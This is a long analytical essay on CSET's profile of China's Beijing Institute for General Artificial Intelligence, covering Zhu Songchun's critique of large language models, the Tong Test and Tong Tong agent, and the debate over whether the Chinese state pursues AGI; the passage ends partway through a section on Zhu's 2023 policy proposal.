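# CSET's Report on the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence and China's Pursuit of AGI

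## What the report found, and the institute it describes

CSET's *Spotlight on Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence* is a short profile of a Chinese state-backed laboratory whose stated aim is to build software as broadly capable as a human mind. Huey-Meei Chang and William Hannas published it in May 2023 through CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research centre at Georgetown University in Washington. The same year, they and two colleagues wrote a longer CSET study, *China's Cognitive AI Research*. In the profile, they mainly argue that the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI), which opened in late 2020, openly pursues human-level AI and is assembling the people and the organisation to attempt it. They also write that BIGAI "formalizes a trend" already visible in Chinese research toward systems that can do many things.

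Chang and Hannas worked from open sources, meaning material that anyone can lawfully obtain, including official notices, scientific papers, CVs and job advertisements. This method suited BIGAI because the institute publicly states its purpose. Hannas had earlier been the Central Intelligence Agency's senior expert on open-source analysis of China, and Chang is CSET's senior specialist in Chinese science and technology.

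The goal is artificial general intelligence, or AGI. CSET's one-page *Summary of Spotlight on Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence* defines it as software that "emulates or exceeds human cognitive ability on most tasks". This definition emphasizes breadth. A chess program can beat every human player but do nothing else, whereas an AGI would have to handle most of the mental tasks people do. The definition sets no threshold for success and doesn't specify which tasks count or who judges performance, which matters whenever a laboratory announces progress.

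Most Western companies pursuing AGI have done so through large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) explains how they work. Developers take a network with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers and train it on terabytes of text, split into words and parts of words. The network learns which pieces tend to occur together and in what order. It can then answer a question by producing a likely continuation, one piece at a time. What it learns during this training comes from statistical patterns in text, not from interaction with the physical world, though developers now add a good deal of further training, and many models also handle images and sound.

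### The institute and its director

BIGAI is a non-profit organisation. According to Peking University's recruitment notice, *Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence* (2022), it is backed by the Beijing city government and China's Ministry of Science and Technology, and works with Peking University and Tsinghua University, the country's two most prestigious. One of its two centres does research in seven fields, from vision and robotics to groups of interacting agents. The other does the engineering, including an operating system and a programming language for general AI. *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) dates the institute's founding to September 2020 and notes that it was still advertising for staff early the next year. According to CSET's longer study, BIGAI became the host of China's only national key laboratory of general AI in October 2022, but BIGAI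 dates the laboratory to 2023 and credits Peking University as co-founder.

BIGAI is separate from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), an older body with which it is easily confused. The city's science and technology commission and Haidian District launched BAAI in November 2018. Within three years it had helped to publish more than 1,470 papers, according to the Beijing Municipal Government. BAAI became known for its large models, and Tang Jie, one of its leading figures, has designed several Chinese language models and founded the AI company Zhipu. The two bodies have some people in common. In 2023 BAAI's head, Huang Tiejun, was also vice-dean of the Peking University AI institute, whose dean is BIGAI's director. Chang and Hannas count that university institute as part of the BIGAI consortium. But findings about either BIGAI or BAAI, especially about its methods, do not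 carry over to the other.

BIGAI's founder and director is Zhu Songchun, who publishes in English as Song-Chun Zhu. He comes from near Ezhou, in Hubei province, and went to Harvard in 1992, where his doctoral supervisor was David Mumford, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician who had turned to computer vision. The Guardian's *‘I have to do it’* (2025) describes his short spells at Brown, Stanford and Ohio State before he moved in 2002 to the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), where he won tenure at 33. In 2004 (2005 in other accounts), he and a Microsoft executive set up the Lotus Hill Institute in Ezhou, whose staff labelled more than half a million images for training vision systems. He closed it in 2010, having lost faith in learning from ever larger datasets. In August 2020, after 28 years in the United States, he moved back to China to lead the new institute and take up chairs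 at Peking and Tsinghua universities. Mark Nitzberg, a friend from Harvard, recalled Zhu telling him that the Chinese side was offering resources he could never get in America.

### Aims, people and method

Chang and Hannas call BIGAI unique among Chinese AI laboratories in openly embracing AGI as its "sole mission". The Chinese term in the institute's name can also mean "general-purpose AI", a much weaker ambition, but BIGAI clearly means the stronger one, since its English *About Us* page describes "a dedicated team in pursuit of artificial general intelligence". "Unique" is now less accurate, because by 2025 Hannas and colleagues were writing that DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose chatbot surprised the industry that January, and other Chinese companies and institutes had the same aim. BIGAI remains distinctive as a state-backed body with no other declared business.

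According to CSET's one-page summary, BIGAI has premises for a staff of 1,000, a figure that describes capacity rather than headcount. The space was intended for graduates of China's top universities, recruits from abroad, and elite students already in training. Some of those students belonged to a joint AGI programme under Zhu at Peking and Tsinghua. Peking University's 2021 article *最强联合PLUS！北大清华通用人工智能实验班开启！* reports that the Peking class had begun that spring and that Tsinghua was admitting its own.

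The summary also describes BIGAI as "amalgamated operationally" with the AI centres of both universities, which makes its people hard to count. For their longer study, Hannas, Chang and their colleagues collected 850 papers, nearly all from 2018 to 2022, on topics they judged to be steps toward AGI. BIGAI appeared as an affiliation on 39 of them, ninth among Chinese institutions, compared with 153 for Peking University and 139 for Tsinghua. That is respectable for an institute that existed for only about the last two years of the period, but small relative to its floor space. Some of the 39 are probably university papers too, since authors could list more than one employer.

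Chang and Hannas described the core of the staff as some 30 top scientists with degrees from leading American and British research universities, several of whom had trained under US government programmes. "Top" is a judgment, but the degrees are easy to check in the researchers' published CVs. Yang Yaodong, who works on reinforcement learning (training a system by reward) at BIGAI, was previously a principal research scientist at Huawei in Britain and an assistant professor at King's College London. Authors in the 850-paper collection listed UCLA as an affiliation 28 times, and Carnegie Mellon and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology four times each, a gap that CSET's longer study attributes to Zhu's influence. Even so, the study concluded that foreign contributions support Chinese AGI research without driving it, and the summary of the BIGAI profile likewise calls the institute "a Chinese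 enterprise in spirit and approach".

Chang and Hannas write in the executive summary that BIGAI "by choice" is not pursuing the very large language models that OpenAI and Google champion. In May 2023, half a year after ChatGPT's release, that was an unusual position for a laboratory aiming at AGI. Zhu considered such models methodologically mistaken and economically infeasible. He proposed instead "small data, big task", meaning AI that learns from few examples and can then do many different things. BIGAI still lists dialogue and language understanding among its research areas. Chang and Hannas describe BIGAI's alternative as research on "brain cognition and neuroscience". On its own page, BIGAI credits cognitive science and developmental psychology and does not mention neuroscience, so the executive summary may make the work sound closer to brain research than it is.

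Chang and Hannas also report that Zhu told high-level state bodies that his project was as important as "two bombs, one satellite", the programme that gave China nuclear weapons, missiles and its first satellite. The comparison shows how Zhu wanted officials to see the project, but it is weaker evidence of how they saw it.

The report cautiously concludes that BIGAI "in principle" puts China on the same footing as the United States and Britain, where companies are also working toward AGI, and that this raises concerns about AI safety and national security. It presents the two concerns together, though they can point to different policies. If the fear is that any sufficiently capable system might escape its makers' control, a Chinese laboratory is one more place where that could happen, and its scientists are worth talking to. Talking to them looks like a risk, however, if the fear is that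 a rival state will build AGI first, because they are then competitors.

### The recommendation

Chang and Hannas made a modest recommendation. In CSET's executive summary, they encouraged policymakers in the United States and allied governments to watch Chinese work on AI more closely, "through open sources especially, as a foundation for practical engagement". The recommendation covers Chinese AI as a whole, with BIGAI as an example. The summary contains no call for sanctions, export controls or an American crash programme to match the Chinese one.

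"Practical engagement" is a loose phrase, and CSET's longer study is the best guide to its meaning. The study welcomed contact with Chinese scientists working on advanced AI and proposed using existing ties between researchers for outreach on shared concerns, including AI safety. It also called for a professional staff to follow foreign research through public material, arguing that the United States and its allies could not then do so in enough detail to make rational decisions. To argue for openness, it cited the Cold War "missile gap", the textbook case of false assumptions about a rival feeding a cycle of measures and countermeasures. According to the study, a country that cannot judge a rival's science from published work will try to steal the information, and both sides will then hide more. The study stopped well short of recommending trust, and warned against unilateral restrictions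 on AGI development and against agreements that nobody can verify.

Reading what another country publishes takes few resources, so it can be worth doing even if BIGAI has only a small chance of success. The authors do this kind of monitoring professionally, and a sceptical reader may want to discount their enthusiasm for it a little, but the case for it does not depend on their enthusiasm.

### Evidence and inference

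Much of the profile consists of facts that readers can check, such as the institute's stated aims, its backers, its university ties and the careers of its staff. The claims that gave it weight in policy, including the claim that the project is credible, are inferences from those facts. CSET's executive summary bases the project's credibility on Zhu's work in precursor disciplines, his professional network and his "openness to methodological alternatives". His career supports the first two, but the third is more doubtful. Zhu was open to alternatives to neural networks, the technology underlying large language models, but much less open to neural networks themselves. A former doctoral student at UCLA told The Guardian that Zhu had berated him several times for slipping them into his papers. Whether that shows independence of mind or stubbornness depends on whether the mainstream method can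 reach AGI, which was the point in dispute. All three grounds concern Zhu's standing rather than any result BIGAI had achieved.

The other inference is about strategic importance. Chang and Hannas write that a Chinese AGI programme would have an impact if it succeeded, which is hard to dispute. They also make a stronger claim, that BIGAI's sponsors regard it as a key element in global competition. That claim is about what officials think, so it can't be settled from the institute's own writing.

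Some of the published descriptions of BIGAI are promotional. The 2022 notice in which Peking University described BIGAI's hope of becoming a "technology elite force" was a job advertisement that also offered competitive salaries and help with housing and schooling. One of the sources for CSET's longer study was *Toward General Artificial Intelligence*, a 50-page pamphlet that BIGAI issued in late 2022. The institute still publishes a brochure under the same Chinese title, and the edition available as the World Robot Conference's *迈向通用人工智能* (2026) presents Zhu as a "strategic scientist" who came home to found BIGAI. CSET's one-page summary of 2023 uses the same label for him. Although Chang and Hannas put it in quotation marks, its use shows how readily outsiders can adopt an institute's vocabulary. Later coverage needs the same care, since BIGAI's *AI gets a mind of its own*, a 2025 feature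 on Zhu's work, includes a note that BIGAI and Peking University's AI institute supported the article.

Material like this can establish what BIGAI wants people to believe it is doing, but not how many of its thousand desks are occupied, whether a demonstration would work outside the laboratory, or whether the ministry that helps fund the institute shares its director's ambitions. The public record may also understate the institute's work as well as exaggerate it. CSET's longer study cautions that countries typically do not share strategic research, so the most important work may be missing.

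That study partly addressed this difficulty by comparing what Chinese scientists said they were doing with what they published. Its authors found Chinese papers in every area they had identified as supporting general AI, and concluded that the effort was genuine. This is good evidence that AGI was more than a slogan for winning grants, but it is only evidence of activity. The authors also relied on expert opinion to select the papers, and they admitted that outsiders cannot reproduce it. They conceded, too, that modelling human cognition, the approach BIGAI had committed itself to, might be neither the quickest nor the most likely route to AGI.

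## How BIGAI proposes to build general AI, and how its case against large language models has fared

Zhu thinks that large language models need too much data and learn too little from it. *AI*, an essay he wrote while at UCLA, compares the parrot, which repeats phrases it has heard often enough, with the crow, which solves problems it has never seen before. Parrots and the chatbots of that time could talk, he wrote, but they couldn't connect their words to objects, people or causes. He wanted AI researchers to take the crow as their model.

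### The crow and the parrot

His example comes from Japan, where wild carrion crows have used cars as nutcrackers since at least the 1990s. As Zhu tells it, a crow drops a nut from the air but the shell doesn't break, so it leaves the nut on a road. A car crushes the shell, but the food is now in traffic, so the crow watches a junction. It has to work out that cars stop when certain lights change, that the crossing and the pedestrian signal work together, which light controls which traffic, and that all of this matters for getting its food. It then perches on a wire above a different crossing, which makes sense only if the same causes operate there. It drops the nut, waits for a car and then for the signal, and walks out to eat.

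Nobody gave the crow labelled examples, and it could not learn by repeated failure, because one bad attempt would have killed it. Zhu concludes that an understanding of causes can substitute for data, an approach he calls "small data, big task". In the opposite approach, "big data, small task", engineers collect an enormous number of examples to train a system to do one narrow thing, such as recognising faces. Hannas and colleagues put language models in the second category because the models' basic training has a single aim, prediction.

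Zhu's contrast depends mainly on whether prediction really is a small task. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, thinks that models that predict the next symbol well are already reasoning. To predict the last line of a detective story, for example, it helps to have worked out who did it. If Hinton is right, one narrow objective can force a system to acquire many abilities, and Zhu's contrast is much weaker.

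The crow's behavior also doesn't clearly show understanding, since a bird that had learned by trial and error that stopped cars are safe would behave much like one that understood traffic lights. A crow also starts life with a brain shaped by hundreds of millions of years of evolution, which Zhu has acknowledged might count as a very long training run. He also granted that the parrot's kind of intelligence was commercially viable for some uses.

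Zhu's argument can be made without the comparison to birds. A system that has learned only which things tend to occur together may fail when circumstances change, and more data will cover more of the unusual cases but never all of them. A system that has learned what causes what can work out a case it has never seen. People also rarely write down the most basic facts about the world, because every reader already knows them, so a system that learns only from text may miss what a small child learns by handling a cup.

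### Five kinds of common sense

*Dark, Beyond Deep* (Zhu, Gao et al., 2020) sets out what a crow-like system would need to know. Its first author, Yixin Zhu, was then at Song-Chun Zhu's laboratory at UCLA, and the team included Joshua Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at MIT. The term "dark" comes from physics, where dark matter is invisible but helps to explain how visible matter moves. In a picture, dark things appear in no pixel but explain why the scene looks as it does.

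Their main illustration is a photograph of a kitchen. A viewer knows that water is about to come out of the kettle, though the water is out of sight, and understands that somebody stood the ketchup bottle upside down so that gravity would bring the ketchup to the opening. A dog seems to float until the viewer realises that it must be on a glass table. A program that only labels objects could name the kettle, the bottle and the dog without inferring any of this.

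The paper sorts such knowledge into five kinds. Causality, the most basic, concerns what makes things change, as when pouring empties a cup. Physics covers what will stand, fall or flow, and lets a viewer infer the glass table. Functionality is what a person can do with an object or place, such as sit on a chair, whatever its shape. Intent is what other people are trying to achieve, as with the upturned bottle. Utility is what an agent values, which determines the actions it will choose.

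The group had tried the idea on a small scale in 2015. Its program was shown an example of someone shovelling soil and then had to choose a tool for the same job from a new set of objects. Given ordinary tools, it ranked a shovel first and a brush second. Given household objects, it ranked a pan first and a cup second, and it also worked out where to hold each one and which part should touch the soil. The program did learn from very little, but partly because its designers had already supplied a way of representing shapes, movements and physical effects. Other researchers prefer to let a system discover such structure from data, and the success of language models has mostly supported their approach.

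### What counts as general, and how to test it

Zhu's idea of general AI differs from the one in CSET's profile. In *Song-Chun Zhu* (Yuan, 2025), an interview for a Chinese state-run news service, he sets three requirements. A general AI must be able to take on unlimited tasks rather than a predefined list, notice for itself what needs doing, and make decisions driven by its own values, whereas today's systems are passively driven by data.

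CSET's definition, by contrast, requires only that software match people at most mental tasks. A system could meet one definition without meeting the other. A crow finds its own tasks and acts on its own values, but it can do almost none of the mental work that people do. A language model might do most of that work and still act only when someone types a request. Much of the argument over whether Zhu has been right therefore depends on which definition is used.

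To measure progress toward his version, BIGAI designed the Tong Test, named after the Chinese word for "general". In *The Tong Test*, Peng, Han and colleagues (2024) proposed placing an AI in a simulated world with objects and other characters, where the software can generate endless new tasks. This makes it harder for developers to train for specific questions, as they can with a fixed exam. The test grades systems on five levels. According to Hannas and colleagues, it covers five abilities (vision, language, cognition, movement and learning) and five tiers of values, from elementary self-interest through social values to the values of a group.

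BIGAI's *Science杂志报道中国科研团队AGI突破*, which reprints the 2025 feature that the institute supported, describes a sample task in which a baby sits on the floor crying and nobody tells the AI to do anything. To respond well, the AI has to notice the baby, guess what is wrong, care enough to act, and choose something that would help. BIGAI scores values separately from abilities because a system could have every ability the task requires and still fail if it placed no value on helping the baby.

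The theory behind the test describes any agent by three components, C, U and V. C is the cognitive architecture, which the agent uses to think and decide. U and V are sets of functions, with U representing what the agent can understand and do, and V representing what it wants. Each agent is a point in a mathematical space, and learning moves the point. The notation is useful for describing agents, but it doesn't provide a method for building good ones.

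Ben Goertzel, a longtime AGI researcher outside BIGAI, welcomed the test with reservations. In Mindplex's *The Tong test for AGI*, he called standardised environments useful for trying out unfinished systems, as long as nobody treats them as definitive measures. He pointed out that general intelligence, unlike temperature, has no precise definition. His caution matters most where BIGAI converts test results into ages.

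### Tong Tong

BIGAI's best-known creation is Tong Tong, a virtual girl it unveiled in Beijing in January 2024. In remarks to the broadcaster CGTN that Geopolitechs' *What is AGI* reproduces, Zhu said Tong Tong's world began as one small room with toys on a desktop, where she learned to pick things up and stack them. BIGAI then gave her a larger room to walk and dance in, an apartment with a family, a younger brother, and a kindergarten. By the time of the interview, she lived in a simulated town, where one of her jobs was to find out who was responsible for a stray cat.

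The institute first compared her with a child of three or four, and within months it compared a second version with a child of five or six. A third version followed in March 2026. Yet *朱松纯：中国AI产业，不要被“马斯克信仰”带偏* (晓静, 2026), an interview with Zhu for Tencent's technology news service that July, still gave an age of five to six, and only for some abilities, by the team's own measure. The claimed age therefore barely changed in two years, although the abilities behind it may have.

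Researchers outside BIGAI have done little to check any of this. The institute wrote the test and built both the world it takes place in and the agent being tested. Stating the agent's ability as an age also tends to overstate it, because a five-year-old can do thousands of things that nobody thinks to test. Some descriptions go further. The abstract of a 2025 ICLR talk, *Framework, Prototype, Definition and Benchmark*, calls Tong Tong "self-conscious". It also describes Tong Tong as having goals that generate plans, but that is not evidence of self-consciousness.

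BIGAI's work on values has a firmer basis in a published experiment. *In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment*, which Zhu's team published in *Science Robotics* in 2022, used a computer game in which one person commands three robot scouts searching for a safe route across unknown ground. Only the person knows how much each goal matters, such as speed or exploring more of the map. The scouts propose moves, explain them, and infer the person's priorities from which proposals the person accepts. BIGAI reports that robots and people could complete complex tasks together this way, communicating in real time. The "values" here are weights on a handful of goals in one game, which is a sensible start but far simpler than judging what a crying baby needs.

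### Language models inside BIGAI

BIGAI's researchers do work with large language models, but the institute has not tried to build its own rival to ChatGPT from scratch. In that sense, CSET's point that BIGAI had chosen another route remains fair.

*Absolute Zero: Reinforced Self-play Reasoning with Zero Data* (2025) is the clearest counterexample. In it, researchers from Tsinghua University, BIGAI and Pennsylvania State University had existing language models invent programming puzzles and then solve them. A program that runs code checked the answers and supplied the reward. "Zero data" refers to this later stage, since the models had already been trained on a great deal of text. Even so, the models set their own tasks, though only in programming, and finding one's own tasks is one of Zhu's three requirements.

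BIGAI also uses its simulator to test other people's models. *TongSIM* (2025) describes a trial in which language models that also handle images act in virtual homes. The eight kinds of task include counting objects, choosing a gift, solving puzzles, laying a table and packing luggage. At each step the model receives pictures from several angles and a written description of the scene, then chooses an action, until it finishes or runs out of time. The team gave the models written instructions but no extra training. The trial is easier than acting in a real home because the scene description lists objects with their names, colours and positions, so a model does not have to work out from the pictures that a table is made of glass.

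Zhu himself has co-written studies of language models. Hannas and colleagues list several, including one arguing that models reason through the meanings of words more than through abstract symbols, and another, *Brain in a Vat*, on what the models lack. Taken together, this work suggests that the institute not only studies language models, as a critic reasonably might, but increasingly uses them, while its director denies that they lead to general intelligence.

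### How widely Chinese scientists share the criticism

Like Zhu, many leading Chinese AI scientists doubt that language models can reach general AI by themselves, according to a 2025 report in which Hannas and colleagues collected their public views. Zhang Yaqin, a former president of the search company Baidu, said that the models waste computation and do not truly understand the physical world. Zheng Qinghua, president of Tongji University, said that they are weak at logic and fail to detect their own errors. Zeng Yi, at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, believes that only a system that mirrors the structure of the human brain can reach general AI.

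Tang Jie and Huang Tiejun both proposed adding to language models. Tang, who builds them, thought that making them larger still had a long way to go but did not guarantee general AI, and he wanted to connect them to the world. Huang, of BAAI, wanted to combine them with robots and brain-inspired methods. Zhu's position is harsher. He compared the achievements of China's large models to climbing Everest when the goal is to reach the moon, which implies that further progress of the same kind won't lead to general AI.

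The report's second body of evidence, a set of research papers, is weaker than the interviews. CSET searched for papers that mention both general AI and language models, found 78, discarded 15 as off topic, and picked 24 as examples of Chinese work on the models' problems. Several of the 24 look like attempts to improve language models, for instance by adapting them to new tasks more efficiently. One presents ChatGPT as a source of opportunities for economics. The selection shows that Chinese researchers, like researchers everywhere, know the weaknesses of language models and work on them. It can't show how many think the approach is a dead end, because CSET didn't count the papers that take the opposite view.

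### The record by late 2026

Both halves of Zhu's verdict on large models, "methodologically misguided and economically infeasible" in CSET's wording, have had a severe test since 2023.

Hannas and colleagues quote Zhu's most specific charge about method, that large models lack "causal and mathematical reasoning capabilities". The part about mathematics is now false. By late 2026, AI systems built on language models had solved open mathematical problems, some of them famous and decades old, and proof-checking software had verified some of the proofs step by step. Open problems are a very strong test of the parrot theory, since a system cannot repeat a proof that nobody has written. The models may be recombining known techniques, but mathematicians do that too, and it has no bearing on whether a proof is correct.

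The same results count against CSET's own analysts, Hannas and colleagues, who in January 2025 saw no theoretical basis for hoping that reasoning would emerge from ever better prediction. They described models as adequate for cover letters, travel plans and school essays, where a person can judge the output.

Zhu has not changed his mind. In the July 2026 interview he accepted that models had improved at generating language, holding conversations and using tools, but he insisted that an essential gap remained. He said the industry mistakes progress on particular abilities for a sign that AGI is near. He compared a large model to a student who obtains piles of exam papers in advance and never gains any real knowledge. That comparison may fairly explain high scores on old tests, but it does not apply to problems whose answers no one had.

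Zhu's exact wording gives him a better defence. He said that enlarging existing models further would not produce AGI, and in 2025 he complained about the belief that computing power alone is decisive. The systems that prove theorems are more than enlarged versions of the 2023 models, because developers also use reinforcement learning to train them to reason at length and often connect them to tools. Their success therefore does not show that size alone would have been enough. But this defence also means that Zhu is criticising a method that no leading laboratory now relies on by itself.

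The claim that large language models are "economically infeasible" has also fared badly, at least in its plain sense. Companies built the models, attracted an enormous number of users and went on to build bigger ones. The feature that BIGAI supported in 2025 presented DeepSeek's chatbot, which it said cost under $6 million to train, as welcome news for Zhu. The chatbot helped his case in one way, because it suggested that clever design could replace some computing power. But DeepSeek's system is a large language model, so its low cost weakens the argument that such models are too expensive to be practical.

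By 2026 Zhu was making a narrower economic argument. He told 晓静 that AI had become a bubble in which revenue could not cover the costs of training and running models, and he distinguished a useful tool from a step toward AGI. The article itself noted that heavy spending was putting pressure on the cash flow of American technology companies. A bust would hurt investors and slow the work, but it would not show that the method had failed, just as the dot-com crash did not show that the internet didn't work.

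Other parts of Zhu's case still hold. Language models learn from vastly more words than any child hears, so his point about small data describes a real difference, though it has been less of an obstacle than he expected. Mathematics also suits these models unusually well because a computer can often check an answer and reward the model for getting it right, whereas no comparable check exists for a task like comforting a baby. The models' inner workings remain hard to interpret, as Zhu said they would be.

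It is less clear whether language models meet Zhu's requirement that an AI find its own tasks. Language-model agents can now work for long stretches on large software projects and break them into smaller jobs as they go, but a person usually sets the overall goal, which falls short of what Zhu means. Developers also train models to follow stated values, but he wants values that motivate an AI to act in the first place. It is debatable whether an AI should have such motives, and a system without them could still meet CSET's definition of AGI.

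In 2026 Zhu put most of his emphasis on social intelligence: reading intentions, catching what people leave unsaid, and working within a web of rights and duties. He called this the last barrier to AGI and compared every current large model's performance on it to a blank exam paper. Intent was already among the five kinds of common sense in 2020, so he did not invent the requirement to escape the mathematical results. But "blank" is too strong. Hannas and colleagues, who are themselves skeptical of language models, reported that GPT-4 had improved on tests of reasoning about other people's mental states, where its predecessor had shown deficits. Such written tests are easier than living with a family, and today's models probably fall somewhere between no social understanding and full understanding.

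The remaining weaknesses of language models are not evidence that BIGAI's method would do better, because Zhu could be right about what the models lack but wrong about how to supply it. The obvious experiment is to have Tong Tong and a leading language model pack the same suitcase in the same unfamiliar house, which BIGAI already has, with outsiders choosing the tasks and marking the results.

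## Does BIGAI show that China's government is pursuing AGI?

BIGAI's public funding suggests that some officials thought Zhu's project worth supporting, but analysts disagree about how much more the institute's existence shows. Hannas and Chang see BIGAI as part of a national effort to build AGI. Matthew Johnson of the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute that studies Chinese official documents, makes the same argument more strongly. Other analysts think that Chinese leaders mostly want AI that is useful across the economy, and that BIGAI is one institute with an unusual mission.

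### The case that AGI is a state goal

In July 2017, China's cabinet, the State Council, issued the New Generation AI Development Plan, which aimed to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. In their July 2023 study for CSET, Hannas, Chang and two colleagues write that China used this plan to announce its intent to create "broadly capable" AI, which they also call AGI. To check whether scientists were acting on that intent, they collected 850 papers by searching in Chinese and English for a dozen topics such as memory, embodiment and common-sense reasoning.

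The papers had more than 2,000 authors, and 61 discussed AGI itself rather than one of its components. The team had earlier listed 20 Chinese organisations with a declared interest in general AI. Seventeen of them appeared in the collection, with an average of about 25 papers each, compared with about four for all Chinese institutions. So most of the organisations that declared an interest in general AI also published on it, though large institutions publish more on almost every subject.

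The collection can't show what share of Chinese research this work made up. The team set aside thousands of papers on self-driving cars, drones, face recognition and similar applications, and they state that the remaining papers don't represent Chinese AI research in general. They also searched by government funding codes and gave papers credit for national funding, so finding state money among the 850 papers proves little about state direction. They calculated that five Beijing institutions account for 70 per cent of the collection by adding the institutions' totals, which would count a joint paper by BIGAI and Peking University twice.

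Hannas and colleagues' May 2025 study of Wuhan offers more concrete evidence. In 2021, the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, the technology company Huawei and a local development zone announced a "general AI platform" to supply the city's industry and laboratories with AI. The next year, Peking University led the creation of a second institute there, with Zhu as chief scientist. Its main project is a "large-scale social simulator", a virtual society in which officials could test policies before adopting them. Version 1.0 existed by October 2024, and a BIGAI laboratory head said in March 2025 that it modelled millions of people. Hannas and colleagues describe a cycle in which AI helps run the city, learns from the results and develops toward AGI, an approach that would then extend to the rest of China.

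The Wuhan project shows that public bodies outside Beijing also support Zhu, but it is weaker evidence of what they hope to get from that support. Zhu listed managing megacities and monitoring population flows among the simulator's uses, and a city government with no interest in AGI might want both. Hannas and colleagues also cite a January 2025 funding guide from the National Natural Science Foundation as confirmation of state backing. The guide has a section on AGI research, but the passage they quote calls for realistic simulated environments and doesn't mention Wuhan or the simulator.

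Hannas put the case moderately in an interview with Kuo in *China's National Power and Artificial Intelligence*, saying that China was pursuing large language models as furiously as everyone else but was also "shrewdly hedging its bets" on other routes to advanced AI.

In *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, Johnson (2025) goes much further and calls AGI a top-priority project of the Communist Party's planners. He traces the idea from the 2017 plan through BIGAI's founding to a series of local schemes. Inner Mongolia held a general AI competition that drew more than 120 companies, Anhui province adopted a three-year general AI plan, and in April 2025 Shanghai invited work on five branches of general AI, including embodied and brain-inspired intelligence. Johnson also argues that officials can pursue everyday applications and frontier research together, because applications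 bring growth and legitimacy while breakthroughs bring independence from foreign technology. If so, sceptics can't treat a policy focused on applications in factories and hospitals as evidence that officials lack interest in AGI.

But the same argument makes his claim hard to test, because if officials' silence counts as support, it is difficult to say what would show that a government did not have the goal. Johnson concedes that President Xi Jinping did not use the term in a 2018 speech to the Politburo, the Party's top decision-making group, but says that the speech "presupposed" AGI ambitions anyway. He reads Xi's 2025 remarks to the same body as a "tacit endorsement". He also contradicts himself about the 2017 plan, first quoting a phrase that contains the term and later writing that policy in 2017 and 2018 avoided the term.

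### The case that officials want useful AI

ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, published in early 2025, presented a debate between a believer in a Chinese race to AGI and a sceptic, and judged the sceptic's case stronger, especially on government policy. It found no clear evidence that senior policymakers expected AGI soon, and no central project to build it. Some company founders do want AGI. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek has called it his company's destination, and Alibaba's chief executive has called it the ultimate goal. On this view, many people in China are pursuing AGI, including Zhu, but the government has more practical priorities.

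Several later assessments agree. The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025) called the story of a two-sided race "powerful, yet misleading", and Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* contrasted America's fixation on AGI with China's separate races. Geopolitechs suggests that outsiders might think otherwise because Chinese officials say so little about AGI that foreigners resort to guessing, including that China is hiding a crash programme.

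That guess is not easy to rule out. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, argued in June 2025 that there was little evidence of a top-down Chinese AGI effort. But *Reflections on warfare brought by AGI*, a commentary on a translated Chinese military article, notes that he acknowledged he could not see what was happening in the defence sector.

### What the Chinese term means

Much of the disagreement is about what 通用人工智能 (*tongyong rengong zhineng*) means. The first two characters mean "general" or "general-purpose", and the other four are the usual Chinese term for artificial intelligence. In *China's Advanced AI Research*, Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2022) examined hundreds of Chinese documents and concluded that the term covers a broad search for more capable AI, which might turn out less able than a person, about as able, or more able. A variant that follows the English word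 order more closely, 人工通用智能, was far less common. They used "general AI" instead of "AGI", which they considered ambiguous and too closely tied to human-level intelligence. They still did not consider the Chinese effort harmless, because AI that worked well in unfamiliar situations would matter greatly whether or not it resembled a human mind.

In their later work, the two lead authors returned to the term "AGI". In the BIGAI profile they defined it by human ability, which suits BIGAI. In the Wuhan study they gave a similar definition and described AGI as a goal of the national government. Their definition became much more demanding over three years, but the 2017 plan, one of their main sources for the government's intentions, did not change.

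The plan itself gives limited support to the stronger meaning. The phrase Johnson quotes appears in a box listing research topics, under "big data intelligence", the first of eight headings. DigiChina's *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017), an English version by China specialists, translates it as "common AI data models and theories", which few readers would connect with human-level AI. A bolder passage calls for intelligence whose learning and reflection "approach or exceed human intelligence levels", but it concerns people and machines working together. Chinese planners were ambitious in 2017, but they had not made a machine with human abilities a national objective.

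CSET's translation of Yuan's 2025 interview with Zhu has "general purpose AI" in the title. In a footnote, the translator explains that Chinese writers usually use the term to mean a broadly capable AI rather than one that resembles human cognition. That may be true of most Chinese writers, but Zhu is an exception. In the same interview he says that the range of what an artificial mind can express should be equivalent to a human's, and he told the Global Times (2024) that general AI depends on giving machines a "mind of their own". The officials who approved his institute's name, however, could have understood the term in its usual sense, as broadly capable AI.

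The footnote is also less conclusive than it seems, because a system could match human ability without thinking like a human. An official who wants "general-purpose AI" may therefore have a modest goal or a very ambitious one.

Official usage leans toward the modest sense. In June 2025 the industry ministry told its units to plan for "general" and "industry-specific" large models together, using *tongyong* for models that serve many purposes rather than one. ChinaTalk's sceptic cites a 2023 article in *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, which drew the same contrast and described general-purpose AI as at an early stage. The state-run *Economic Daily* gave a more demanding definition, which listed universality, autonomy, creativity and the ability to learn. Xinhua, the state news agency, used "artificial general intelligence" in its English report on the draft five-year plan, *China to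 advance smart economy, promote digital, intelligent development* (2026), though its translators may simply have chosen the standard equivalent.

The acceptance criteria for state-funded general AI projects might resolve this where better dictionaries will not, because the criteria would show what officials expect to receive. Requiring a system to match people across many unfamiliar tasks would support Hannas and Johnson, while requiring one model to serve several industries would support the sceptics.

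### From Zhu's proposal to the five-year plan

In March 2023, Zhu compared AGI to "two bombs, one satellite" in a proposal to the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference (CPPCC), whose members advise the state but do not make law. ChinaTalk's *AI Proposals at 'Two Sessions'* translates him as saying that AGI would have the influence of an "atomic bomb" in information technology and would disrupt military affairs, industry and social governance. He asked the state to organise research, companies and investment funds around AGI at the national level, all under domestic control. He also warned that the gap with the United States might widen, citing Microsoft's multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI.

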